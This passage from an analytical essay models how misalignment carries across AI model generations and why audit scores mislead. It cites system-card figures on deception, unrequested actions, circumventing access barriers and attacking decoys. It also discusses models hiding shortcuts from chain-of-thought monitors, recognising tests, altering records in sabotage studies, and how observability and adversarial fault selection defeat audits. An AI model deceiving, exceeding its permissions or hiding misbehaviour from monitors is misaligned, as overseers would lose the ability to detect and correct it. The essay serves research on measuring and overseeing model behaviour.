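| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

In ordinary traffic, the deception rate fell, rose and then fell again, with step ratios of 0.44, 3.7 and 0.21. It ended at a third of its original level, but comparing only the first and last figures misses the rise in between. The middle ratio is the least certain, because the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 figures come from different cards and different samples of traffic. But the GPT-5.2 card supports a rise, because it shows GPT-5.2's rate far below GPT-5.1's and only slightly below GPT-5's.

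The first fall partly reflects deliberate repair. While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some tasks were too large or required access the model lacked, some had broken tools, and others asked about a missing image. The last three rows of the table show results from tests of the same kinds of situation.

Later models kept these improvements to very different degrees. Models stayed honest about broken tools through GPT-5.2, but by then they had largely stopped admitting when images were missing. When an image was missing, GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 54% of cases if the prompt allowed a flexible answer format, and in 89% if it required a strict one, such as only a whole number. OpenAI attributes this to the model putting following instructions ahead of admitting that it could not answer. If so, strengthening one desirable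 trait weakened another, which a recursion with a single error e cannot represent.

The rise in coding deception may be less serious than it looks. In some tasks, the request did not match the code GPT-5.2 had been given, and the model tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, since the model attempted the work and did not falsely claim success.

### Comparisons between neighbouring releases

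OpenAI changed its method with GPT-5.4. It took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new last reply to each, and labelled the new replies. This comparison is fairer because both models reply to the same conversations. But OpenAI reported the results by category of deception, so the series of overall rates ends with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in some categories and worse in others.

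OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 redo steps from its employees' coding sessions. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all of its faults were minor. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Both models misbehaved seriously (level 3 on a scale up to 4) in 0.01% of cases. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 also took or attempted actions that users had not asked for, though rarely.

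The GPT-5.5 card contains one longer series, in which four models were given the same test of deliberately difficult conversations in nine categories of forbidden content. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's apparent errors in the hate category to harmless translation requests. Without that category, the average error rate was 9.7% for GPT-5.1, 6.2% for GPT-5.2, 6.5% for GPT-5.4 and 7.6% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found most of the increases after GPT-5.2 too small to distinguish from chance. The series resembles a lineage that has reached its fixed point, but a single repair in GPT-5.2 followed by similar training each time could equally explain it.

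The largest published comparison of neighbouring models is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redid the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks, and a monitor graded the results. The table adds several other tests of the same two models. The office tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and the confirmation policy told the models when to ask the user before acting.

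| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.47 |
| Milder misbehaviour in coding tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% | 0.70 |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | 0.30 |
| Harmful outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% | 0.18 |
| The same tasks with a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 0.38 |
| Attacking a planted decoy in hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | 0 |

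The step ratio between these two models ranges from 0 to 0.70, depending on the test. Even on the same office tasks, it doubles when the models receive a confirmation policy, because the policy helps the older model more. Some faults also became more common. For example, GPT-6 Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor.

The figure for serious misbehaviour is less precise than one might expect from 54,218 tasks, because it is based on 73 flags for one model and 34 for the other. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the step ratio is about 0.31 to 0.70.

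These comparisons cannot be combined into a longer chain. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The reported rate of serious misbehaviour was 0.01% for GPT-5.5 and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but between the two measurements OpenAI changed the tasks and increased the number of categories that the monitor tracked from six to eleven.

Much of the improvement probably came from fixing known faults. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned its failures into new tests. OpenAI found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. It also designed the decoy test after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. It did not train GPT-6 Astra on similar decoys, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

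The observed rate of misbehaviour can also fall sharply because models have learned to evade detection. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, wrote that much lower rates in future models could make it more concerned for this reason.

### Two generations of four model families

Most published series come from the companies that made the models. An exception is *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), by researchers at the data company Appen. They gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families that can process both text and images. Twenty-six specialists wrote the prompts to elicit help with illegal or unethical acts or disinformation. Half were text only, and the other half expressed the same requests with an image. Human raters who did not know which model had answered gave 82,256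 harm ratings.

The table shows the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful answer.

| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

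Ford and colleagues give the overall changes as +8%, +10%, −7% and −5%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the Claude rate roughly doubled and the GPT rate rose by about two fifths, while the other two fell by little more than a tenth. The increases might be larger, because the paper's main text gives lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models than its table does, including a rate below 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

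The GPT models became slightly safer against text inputs and much less safe against image inputs, so a developer who tested only text would have recorded an improvement.

Fewer refusals explain part of the pattern. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors, and a refusal always counts as harmless. Their developers may have wanted this, since a model that refuses too much is less useful. If so, some of the lost safety was a side effect of a deliberate change and is weak evidence of how well the old model's behaviour passed to the new one.

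A parent–offspring regression on the four pairs, with the newer models' overall rates fitted against the older models', also gives a slope of about 0.65. Although this is plausible as a retention coefficient, differences between the developers could produce the slope without any inheritance, as in the earlier example of three companies. It is also unclear whether the older models are parents at all. Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large differ in size, and Ford and colleagues had no access to information about how any of the models were trained.

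### A half-life of four months

EleutherAI estimates from several release histories that the misbehaviour measured by Anthropic's automated audits halves about every four months. It uses this figure in its model of competing AI labour to represent how quickly developers fix known faults.

The data come from five system cards for Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each card reports scores for several older and newer models on the same audit, based on a testing toolkit called Petri. Scores run from 1 (best) to 10. EleutherAI fitted an exponential curve to the fall in scores from older to newer models.

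EleutherAI first subtracted 1 from every score, because no model can score below 1. This subtraction greatly affects the estimated half-life. If scores fall from 3 to 2 in four months, the distance from the floor halves from 2 to 1, so the half-life is four months. Without the subtraction, it would be almost seven months. If the grader's occasional mistakes meant that even a perfectly behaved model scored 1.5, the floor would be 1.5 and the half-life would be about two and a half months.

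The inputs are also imprecise. EleutherAI had two AI models read the values from bar charts, with an estimated error of 0.1 to 0.2 points. For a model that scores 1.5, that error is 20% to 40% of its distance from the floor. Across the five cards, the estimates imply half-lives from about 2.5 to 4.5 months.

The half-life describes audit scores rather than rates of misbehaviour. A fall from 3 to 2 does not mean that a model misbehaves half as often, because the distance between two points on the scale does not correspond to a fixed change in behaviour. EleutherAI expects its figure to understate how quickly developers fix each known fault, because new faults enter the audited categories while developers fix old ones. The audit also changes from card to card, but each card uses the same audit for all its models, which limits the effect of these changes on the estimated fall.

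The half-life does not seem to hold for every company. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 came out about five months apart. With a four-month half-life, 42% of GPT-5.1's error on the difficult conversations would have remained in GPT-5.5, but 79% remained. The tests are too different for this result to refute EleutherAI's estimate, but it is a reason not to apply the estimate to models in general.

### What counts as a generation

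The recursion uses the change per generation, so a half-life in months must be converted. If a generation lasts t months, the share of the score that remains at its end is 0.5^(t/4). The last column uses the lowest and highest half-lives from the five cards.

| Length of a generation | Share remaining, half-life of 4 months | Range across cards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 76–86% |
| 2 months | 71% | 57–74% |
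| 6 months | 35% | 19–40% |

EleutherAI's estimate of six months between major releases gives 35%. But GPT-5.4 came out twelve weeks after GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 seven weeks after that. Counting every release like these as a generation would give closer to 70%. The same history can therefore look like rapid correction or slow decay, depending only on which releases count as generations.

Neither choice counts the steps from parent to successor. OpenAI could update a model twice and publish only the second version, so that one release covers two steps. It could also publish two models that it trained side by side, in which case neither may descend from the other. GPT-5.5's training overlapped with the discovery of the goblins' cause, so release dates are also a poor guide to what each model could have inherited or what its developers knew.

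The choice also affects forecasts. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every two months, then switches to one every month. If each release removes a fixed share of the error, 71% of the error will remain after each one, and its half-life will shrink from four months to two. If progress instead depends on how fast people find and understand faults, the half-life will stay at four months and 84% will remain after each release. Past releases can show which is true only if the pace of releases varied while the pace of safety research did not.

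The converted figure also combines the effects of inheritance and repair. Suppose a new model inherits a share h of its predecessor's measured fault, and the developers then remove a share c of the inherited fault. Ignoring new faults, the share of the predecessor's fault that remains is h × (1 − c). All three rows below fit the figure of 35% for a six-month generation.

| Inherited before repair, h | Removed by repair, c | Remaining |
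|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 35% |
| 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 35% | 0% | 35% |

The release histories in the first and last rows look the same as long as the developers keep repairing the fault. If they stopped repairing it, or stopped noticing it, the lineage in the first row would keep all of the fault, while the lineage in the last row would lose nearly two thirds of it in every generation.

### Family trees of open models

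Open models could provide many more parent–child pairs than the large laboratories do. On Hugging Face, people publish models they fine-tuned from someone else's, and many name the model they started from. These links form family trees in which one base model can have very many descendants.

If an uploader doesn't name a model's parent, researchers can look for it by comparing the model's weights with those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated models. This closeness does not show which model came first, but upload dates can help. When the weights are not public, researchers can compare outputs instead, such as the probabilities that two models assign to the same next word.

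Comparing models' weights can identify different parents than comparing their outputs. Olmo 3's outputs may resemble those of its teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, although it did not start from their weights. A family tree therefore needs separate links for weights and training data, and some models will have several parents.

The most useful cases would be those where someone has fine-tuned several base models on the same data with the same settings. They have then already run the paired experiment described earlier, though for other reasons, and their results would give an estimate of r for that fine-tuning recipe.

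Large numbers of successors would also reduce the noise from individual training runs. In the earlier example, with two parents and one successor each, the margin on r was about ±0.35. Applying each of 100 different recipes to both parents would reduce the margin on the average r to about ±0.035, provided that r varied little between recipes. If r varied a lot, its spread would also be worth knowing.

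The family trees of open models have their own biases. People often start from a model that already does what they want, and they are more likely to publish results they like. Some fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, so an average over all descendants would mix accidental loss of alignment with deliberate removal. Most fine-tuned models also start from their parent's weights, so they can show how well traits survive further training, but not how much would carry over to a newly pretrained model.

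## Did the model change, or did the test?

Every figure in a release history comes from a test, so a score can change even when the model doesn't. A developer may add harder scenarios, replace the model that grades the answers, or tighten the definition of a fault. In the recursion, each of these changes to the test looks like a change in the error e.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

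In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They first asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

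But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. On this view, both versions guessed without checking the numbers, and only the preferred guess had changed.

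Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test.

| GPT-4 version | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

(The 70% follows from the other two figures in its row, if the March result on primes stayed the same.) The fall had shrunk from 95 percentage points to 33.

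The two groups still disagreed about the March version, partly because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than four fifths of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could recognize many of these easy composites, so it looked fairly competent on Chen and colleagues' list but appeared to be guessing on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

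The model had still changed. The June version mostly ignored the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer length fell from 638 characters to 4. On another arithmetic task, whose answers varied from question to question, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the behaviour changed, but see no evidence that the model lost an ability.

Alignment tests can have the same flaw as the list of primes. If every request in a test is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Adding harmless requests would reveal that the model refuses those too.

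### Old models, new audits

Anthropic's system cards allow a more direct check, because each one reports new scores for some older models as well as the new model. EleutherAI tracked individual Claude models from one card to the next and found that their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise. The models had not changed, so the rise came from the audits. Small rises mean little, because the scores were read off bar charts, which introduces error.

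The test did change, according to the cards. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from version 2.0 of the Petri toolkit, in which judge models score each transcript. The judges were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results from Petri 3.0, with newer judges from the same three companies. Newer judges may detect more, or they may simply be stricter.

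The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 lists the same judges as the Opus 4.8 card, so EleutherAI's statement that the judges change with every card is not quite right. A shift between those two cards therefore has some other cause. The scenarios may have changed, since one card reports 346 and the other 173. But 346 is exactly twice 173, and two investigator models (which play the user and probe the model under test) took part, so the larger figure may just count each scenario once per investigator. Between versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9, Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that maintains Petri, also changed how the judge handles branching conversations, so "Petri 3.0" is not a single fixed test.

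Anthropic's larger in-house audit grew from about 770 scenario descriptions in February to about 1,450 in June. Its judge scores nearly every transcript on every measure, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic therefore warns that absolute scores reflect the mix of scenarios as much as the level of concern and are "valuable primarily for comparing models".

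Suppose a model scores 5 in scenarios that invite a particular fault and 1, the minimum, in all others. If a tenth of the scenarios invite the fault, the average score is 1.4. If the developer raises that share to a fifth, the average becomes 1.8. The average is now twice as far above the minimum, though the model behaves as before.

New tests do not always make old models look worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how often Claude models partly refuse to help with AI safety research. Before testing Mythos 5, it made its test environments more realistic and then retested the older models.

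| Model | Partial refusals, earlier test | Partial refusals, later test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 7.2% |

Mythos Preview refused more than twice as often as the two Opus models in the earlier test, but slightly less often than either in the later one. Comparing Mythos Preview's figure from the earlier test with Mythos 5's from the later one gives a step ratio of 0.22, whereas using the later test for both models gives 0.49.

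Some of the change in the figures may come from the models after all. The Institute's earlier figure for Opus 4.8 came from an early snapshot, and its later figures for the older models came from the released versions. A clean comparison needs saved copies of both the exact model and the exact test.

### A table of every model against every audit

The remedy EleutherAI proposes is to run every audit on every model. Two models and two audits are enough to show why.

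| | Old audit | New audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 4% |
| Model B | – | 3% |

A release history usually contains only the figure that each model received at launch. By those figures, misbehaviour seems to rise from 2% to 3%, a step ratio of 1.5. Under the new audit for both models, misbehaviour falls from 4% to 3%, a ratio of 0.75. The ratios differ because the new audit detects twice as much misbehaviour in the same model, as the row for model A shows.

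If the new audit also finds twice as much as the old one in model B, the old audit would have given B 1.5%. Running the old audit on B to fill the empty cell tests that assumption. If it gave B 2.5% instead, the two audits' results would conflict on whether models were improving, probably because the audits measure different faults. Something like this may have happened with partial refusals, where Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the earlier test and better in the later one, although both differences are small.

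A laboratory can build a long history without filling the whole table if each new audit covers at least one model from the previous audit. It can then multiply the step ratios measured within each audit. Errors accumulate, so if every ratio has an independent random error of about 10%, the product of ten has an error of about 32%. Testing several old models under each new audit makes the links between audits more reliable. Anthropic already does some of this. Its card for Claude Opus 5, for example, compares the model with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the company's behavioural audit.

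Filling in old cells later is harder. EleutherAI recommends that developers save model weights, audit software and a representative sample of the work that models did at the time. Some of that work relied on web searches, and the web pages will have changed. Outsiders have even fewer options. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months.

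Even a full table removes only the effect of changing the audit. Each cell is the model's true rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the observability O, the share of that misbehaviour the audit detects. O can differ between models. If the new audit detects 80% of model A's misbehaviour but only 50% of model B's, scores of 4% and 3% correspond to true rates of 5% and 6%, so B is worse despite its lower score. Audit scores alone cannot rule this out, because a score can fall by the same amount whether the model misbehaves less or the audit detects less of its misbehaviour.

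### When new audits stop finding more

Repeated audits of one old model could eventually reveal its true rate of misbehaviour. The model no longer changes, so better audits should find more of its misbehaviour until its score levels off, or saturates, near the true rate.

EleutherAI's model gives this idea a formula. Let m be the accumulated means of detecting misbehaviour and v the accumulated ways in which this model's misbehaviour escapes detection. Then

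O = m/(m + v)

For an old model, v stays fixed while m grows. Suppose the true rate is 6%, v is 1, and m doubles with each new audit.

| Audit | m | Observability | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 8 | 89% | 5.3% |

Once the scores have settled near 6%, researchers can work out that the original audit caught only a third of the misbehaviour. They could do the same for the next model, and see whether auditors were catching a larger or smaller share when it appeared.

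The audit scores approach the true rate of misbehaviour slowly. The fifth audit has sixteen times the detection means (m) of the first and still misses a ninth of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI concedes that the scores could converge too late to inform the decisions that depend on them. If researchers knew that m had doubled between the first two audits, they could calculate the true rate of 6% from the scores of 2% and 3% alone, but nobody measures m directly. For present models, EleutherAI assumes an observability of 50%, within a range of 30% to 90%, based on experiments with monitors and on how often organisations detect cyberattacks themselves.

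A flat score can also mean that auditing has stalled. If m stopped growing at 4, every later audit would return 4.8%, and researchers might mistake that for the true rate. EleutherAI therefore adds a second check, whether new audits still find important faults that older audits missed. It acknowledges that this may not be conclusive, since a lack of new discoveries could mean either that few faults remain or that the auditors have run out of ideas. A capable adversary might even choose which faults to reveal so that both checks gave good results.

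A more direct way to test an audit is to plant faults and see whether it finds them. Anthropic did this with models trained to sabotage the company, and its automated audit identified them with the help of a human reviewer. The reviewer was needed because Anthropic could not distinguish some of the dangerous models from merely unreliable ones by their scores alone. If an audit stops finding planted faults, it has got worse, but an audit that still finds them may miss accidental faults that look different.

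The level at which scores settle may also be too high. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, a model that never misbehaves still scores about 1%. Anthropic also updates its grading criteria for each generation of models, so a new audit may count behaviour that the old one deliberately allowed. New audits also contain tasks that nobody gave to older models, and EleutherAI expects saturation only on tasks typical of the model's own time.

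The old Claude models' scores are still trending upwards, which suggests that their true rates are higher than any published figure, unless the newer judges are stricter.

Tests also saturate from the opposite end, when new models stop failing them. Anthropic has periodically replaced its attacks on browser-using models with stronger ones as successive models became resistant to the old ones. The replacements let the test keep detecting improvement, but they also make the old scores incomparable with the new. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the result of a manipulation test inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated.

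A low score on an old test may also show only that developers fixed the particular model faults that test revealed. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, but when its researchers explored a wider range of simulated workplaces, they still found models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

### When training hides the fault

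A score can fall because training has taught a model to stop showing a fault it still has. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The model can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Suppose that before the penalty, the model took shortcuts in 50 of every 100 tasks, with 40 disclosed in its reasoning and 10 hidden. After the penalty, it took shortcuts in 40, with 16 disclosed and 24 hidden. The total fell by 20%, but an auditor who read only the reasoning would report a fall of 60% and miss that hidden shortcuts had more than doubled.

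In this example, observability falls from 80% to 40%, even for an auditor who notices every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning. The same problem could affect OpenAI's series of deception rates, which came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought. If training discouraged a later model from writing about its deception, its measured deception rate would fall whether or not it deceived less.

A trait can go unseen without any such pressure. The owl preference disappeared from students' answers when researchers removed the default prompt, although traces of it remained in the students' activations.

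### Models that recognise tests

Audits measure how a model behaves in a test, and recent models are increasingly good at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute shows a model two conversations, one real and one simulated, and asks which is the evaluation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the Institute's tests for the Opus 4.6 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 62% of the time, Opus 4.5 72% and Opus 4.6 80%. In its later tests, which used different material, Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, a higher score than the three older models tested with it.

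A model's output may not show that it has recognised a test. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at recognising evaluations, but the possibility of being evaluated came up in only 2.3% of the Institute's interactions with it, compared with about 11% for the two older models. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming, found that this possibility came up often with early versions of Opus 4.6. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

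More realistic tests help in part. Opus 4.8 mentioned testing in 26.3% of cases in one earlier evaluation, but with the Institute's new methods, unprompted mentions almost disappeared in every model it tested. When the Institute asked the models outright, though, they could still tell tests from real use nearly as well as before. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble when the session began with real internal work and ran on a real, isolated computer.

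Test recognition could distort a lineage's history. Suppose every model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If one generation recognises 20% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 3.2%. If the next recognises 60%, its measured rate is 1.6%. The step ratio appears to be 0.5 when it is really 1. Giving both models the same audit does not help, because the newer model recognises more of its tests.

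The actual distortion seems smaller at present. Anthropic's researchers altered models' activations to make the models less suspicious of being tested, then checked whether they behaved worse. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic concluded that recognising a test may modestly reduce misbehaviour in it. Altering Mythos 5's activations did not dramatically change its behaviour. These experiments depend on altering the right activations, and the Institute cautions that models may be able to act on a suspicion they never write down.

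### How noise shrinks the estimate of r

Random error in the scores biases r downwards, even when the audit is fixed and the models hide nothing. Suppose researchers plot successors' scores against their parents' scores for many pairs in which only the parent varies. Some parents with high error scores really are worse than the rest, but others just had bad luck with the questions or the judge, which their successors don't inherit. The measured differences between parents are therefore larger than the real ones, and a smaller share of them seems to pass to successors.

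The size of the bias depends on the reliability of the parents' scores, the share of their variation that reflects real differences:

measured slope = r × reliability

If the parents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.15, about what EleutherAI estimates for reading a bar chart, the reliability is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.15²) = 0.8. A true r of 0.9 then appears as 0.72. After ten generations, a retention of 0.9 leaves 35% of an initial difference, while 0.72 would leave 4%. Someone who trusted the lower figure would therefore expect an early fault to have almost disappeared when about a third of it remained.

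Noise in the successors' scores does less harm. It scatters the points, which makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. Paired experiments such as König and colleagues' also avoid the systematic shrinkage, because the experimenters decide in advance which teacher to damage. Chance errors in the teachers' scores can make the measured gap too wide or too narrow, but they average out over enough questions.

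The same noise can make bad models appear to recover. If parents' average error is 0.2 and the reliability is 0.8, parents that score 0.4 have a true error of about 0.36 on average. Successors that inherited all of that error would also score about 0.36, and a developer who had tried to repair the worst models might credit the repair with the apparent improvement.

The simplest correction is to test each parent twice with different questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the reliability, and dividing 0.72 by a reliability of 0.8 recovers 0.9. This works only for errors that differ between the two tests. If a judge misreads a model's style the same way both times, the correlation will be too high and the correction too small.

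Researchers can also use an earlier generation as an instrument, which here means a measurement that predicts the parent's true error but does not share its noise. They plot both the parents' and the successors' scores against the grandparents' scores. With r = 0.9 at each step and a reliability of 0.8 for the grandparents' scores, the two slopes are

parents on grandparents: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

successors on grandparents: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

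Dividing the second slope by the first gives 0.9. Noise in the grandparents' scores shrinks both slopes by the same factor, so the factor cancels. The result is the retention from parent to successor, even if r was different from grandparent to parent.

This repair works only if the measurement errors of different generations are independent. If one judge scores every generation, the errors may be correlated because, as Anthropic notes, a model that reasons like its grader may receive favourable scores. The grandparent must also affect the successor only through the parent. Reusing old training data breaks this condition, and OpenAI may have broken it when examples that mentioned goblins reached GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Fresh error must also be unrelated to the grandparent's error, which is unlikely if one company's training is consistently weaker than another's. Finally, the grandparents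 must predict the parents reasonably well. If hardly anything passes from grandparent to parent, both slopes are close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise.

Successive commercial releases probably violate several of these conditions. Distillation chains can meet them because researchers control what each generation learns from, but researchers would need many chains whose first teachers differ in the strength of the trait. Vo and colleagues' three owl lineages all started from teachers that mentioned owls in every answer, so their grandparents' scores do not vary.

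## Which parameters of a succession model can the data fix, and which can they not?

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. This is a minimum requirement, because a few noisy measurements can still leave an identifiable parameter very uncertain. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives p·exp(q·x + s) as an example of an unidentifiable model. Raising either p or s multiplies the formula's value by the same factor at every x, so observing that value can never separate p from s.

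More data reduce ordinary uncertainty but don't help with an unidentifiable parameter. As *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) explains, researchers then have to measure something else, take one of the values from another source, or combine the parameters into one that the data determine.

In the most favourable case, the recursion e(n+1) = r·e(n) + b needs very little data. If r and b are constant and researchers measure the error exactly, three generations of one lineage determine both:

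r = (e(2) − e(1))/(e(1) − e(0))

b = e(1) − r·e(0)

If each generation's error is r times the previous generation's error plus b, then successive errors of 0.5, 0.47 and 0.443 give r = 0.027/0.03 = 0.9 and b = 0.47 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.02. This calculation assumes that r and b are constant. If both change at every step, each new generation adds one measurement and two unknowns, so even an endless history would not determine them.

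### A lineage at its fixed point

If every generation has the same error, both differences in the formula for r are zero, so the formula gives 0/0. The data then determine only the fixed point, b/(1 − r), and every r between 0 and 1 fits them perfectly with some b. For example, r = 0.9 with b = 0.02 and r = 0.5 with b = 0.1 both give a steady error of 0.2. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) describes it as common for data to determine some function of the parameters but not their individual values.

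A disturbance would reveal r. If a disturbance raises one generation's error to 0.3, its successor's error is 0.29 if r = 0.9 and 0.25 if r = 0.5. Chance differences between training runs constantly cause small disturbances, so we could estimate r from how long they last if we had a very long record.

A lineage close to its fixed point is nearly as uninformative. From an error of 0.21, the next generation falls to 0.209 if r = 0.9 and to 0.205 if r = 0.5. Reducing the standard error on that generation to half the 0.004 difference takes about 40,000 test questions. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) recommends the profile likelihood for detecting such problems. Researchers fix r at one value after another, find the best b for each, and plot how well the model fits. The plot is flat for a lineage exactly at its fixed point and almost flat for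 one nearby.

### Repair before release

Suppose that before each release the developer removes a share c of all the error, whether inherited or fresh. The recursion becomes

e(n+1) = (1 − c)·(r·e(n) + b) = (1 − c)r·e(n) + (1 − c)b

The history of errors depends only on the products (1 − c)r and (1 − c)b. All three lineages in the table have products of 0.9 and 0.02, so they produce the same history while repair continues. The last column shows what happens if repair stops when the error is 0.2.

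| Share repaired, c | r | b | Error two generations after repair stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

In the last lineage, each model amplifies its parent's faults by 80%, but this can't be seen in the release history. The data determine the ratio b/r, which is 0.022 in all three rows, but that ratio is little help in predicting what would happen without the repair.

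The developer could easily measure c by testing each model just before and just after the repair, because the error after repair divided by the error before it is 1 − c. Published release histories rarely include the error before repair, which is also why the four-month half-life of audit scores could not be split into inheritance and repair.

### Audits that miss some of the misbehaviour

If an audit detects a constant share O of a model's misbehaviour, the measured error is y(n) = O·e(n). Multiplying the recursion by O gives

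y(n+1) = r·y(n) + O·b

The coefficient r is unchanged, so an audit that misses most misbehaviour can still measure retention correctly. The fresh error b appears only in the product O·b. Suppose r = 0.9 and measured misbehaviour has settled at 10%, so O·b = 0.01. If the audit detects all misbehaviour (O = 1), b = 0.01 and the true error is 10%. If it detects a fifth (O = 0.2), b = 0.05 and the true error is 50%.

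*Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, an essay that accompanies EleutherAI's model, draws the same practical conclusion. An observer who sees only 10% of misbehaviour can still track changes in its level, provided that this 10% is a random sample. A reader replied that a rising count of detections means little unless the rate of false alarms stays fixed. The recursion supports both points. If the audit also flags a constant share f of harmless behaviour, then y = f + (O − f)·e, and

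y(n+1) = r·y(n) + (1 − r)·f + (O − f)·b

If the false alarm rate f is constant, the estimate of r is still correct, but the estimate of the fresh error b is too high when the true b is small. If f changes from one audit to the next, the estimate of r is wrong too.

The most serious difficulty arises when observability, O, changes. Suppose a lineage has no fresh error, and in each generation its true error grows by 10% while O falls by 20%. The measured error is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 per generation. After five generations, the true error has risen by 61% and the measured error has fallen by 47%. The data determine only the product of r and the factor by which O changes, so they cannot distinguish this lineage from one with r = 0.88 and constant O.

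With some fresh error, the measured series becomes the sum of two geometric curves, one shrinking at the rate of observability and the other at observability times r. Enough data can determine both rates but may not show which is which, and swapping them can completely change the conclusion. Preston and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a sum of two exponential curves, although swapping the rates there changes nothing.

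| Generation | Measured error | Lineage A: true error | Lineage A: observability | Lineage B: true error | Lineage B: observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10% | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 15% | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 17.5% | 32% | 35% | 16% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 75% | 6.4% |

Lineage A has r = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and its error is levelling off at 20%. Lineage B has r = 2 and b = 0.05, and its error would reach the maximum of 100% in the next generation. Their audit results are identical, and the last two look like an improvement.

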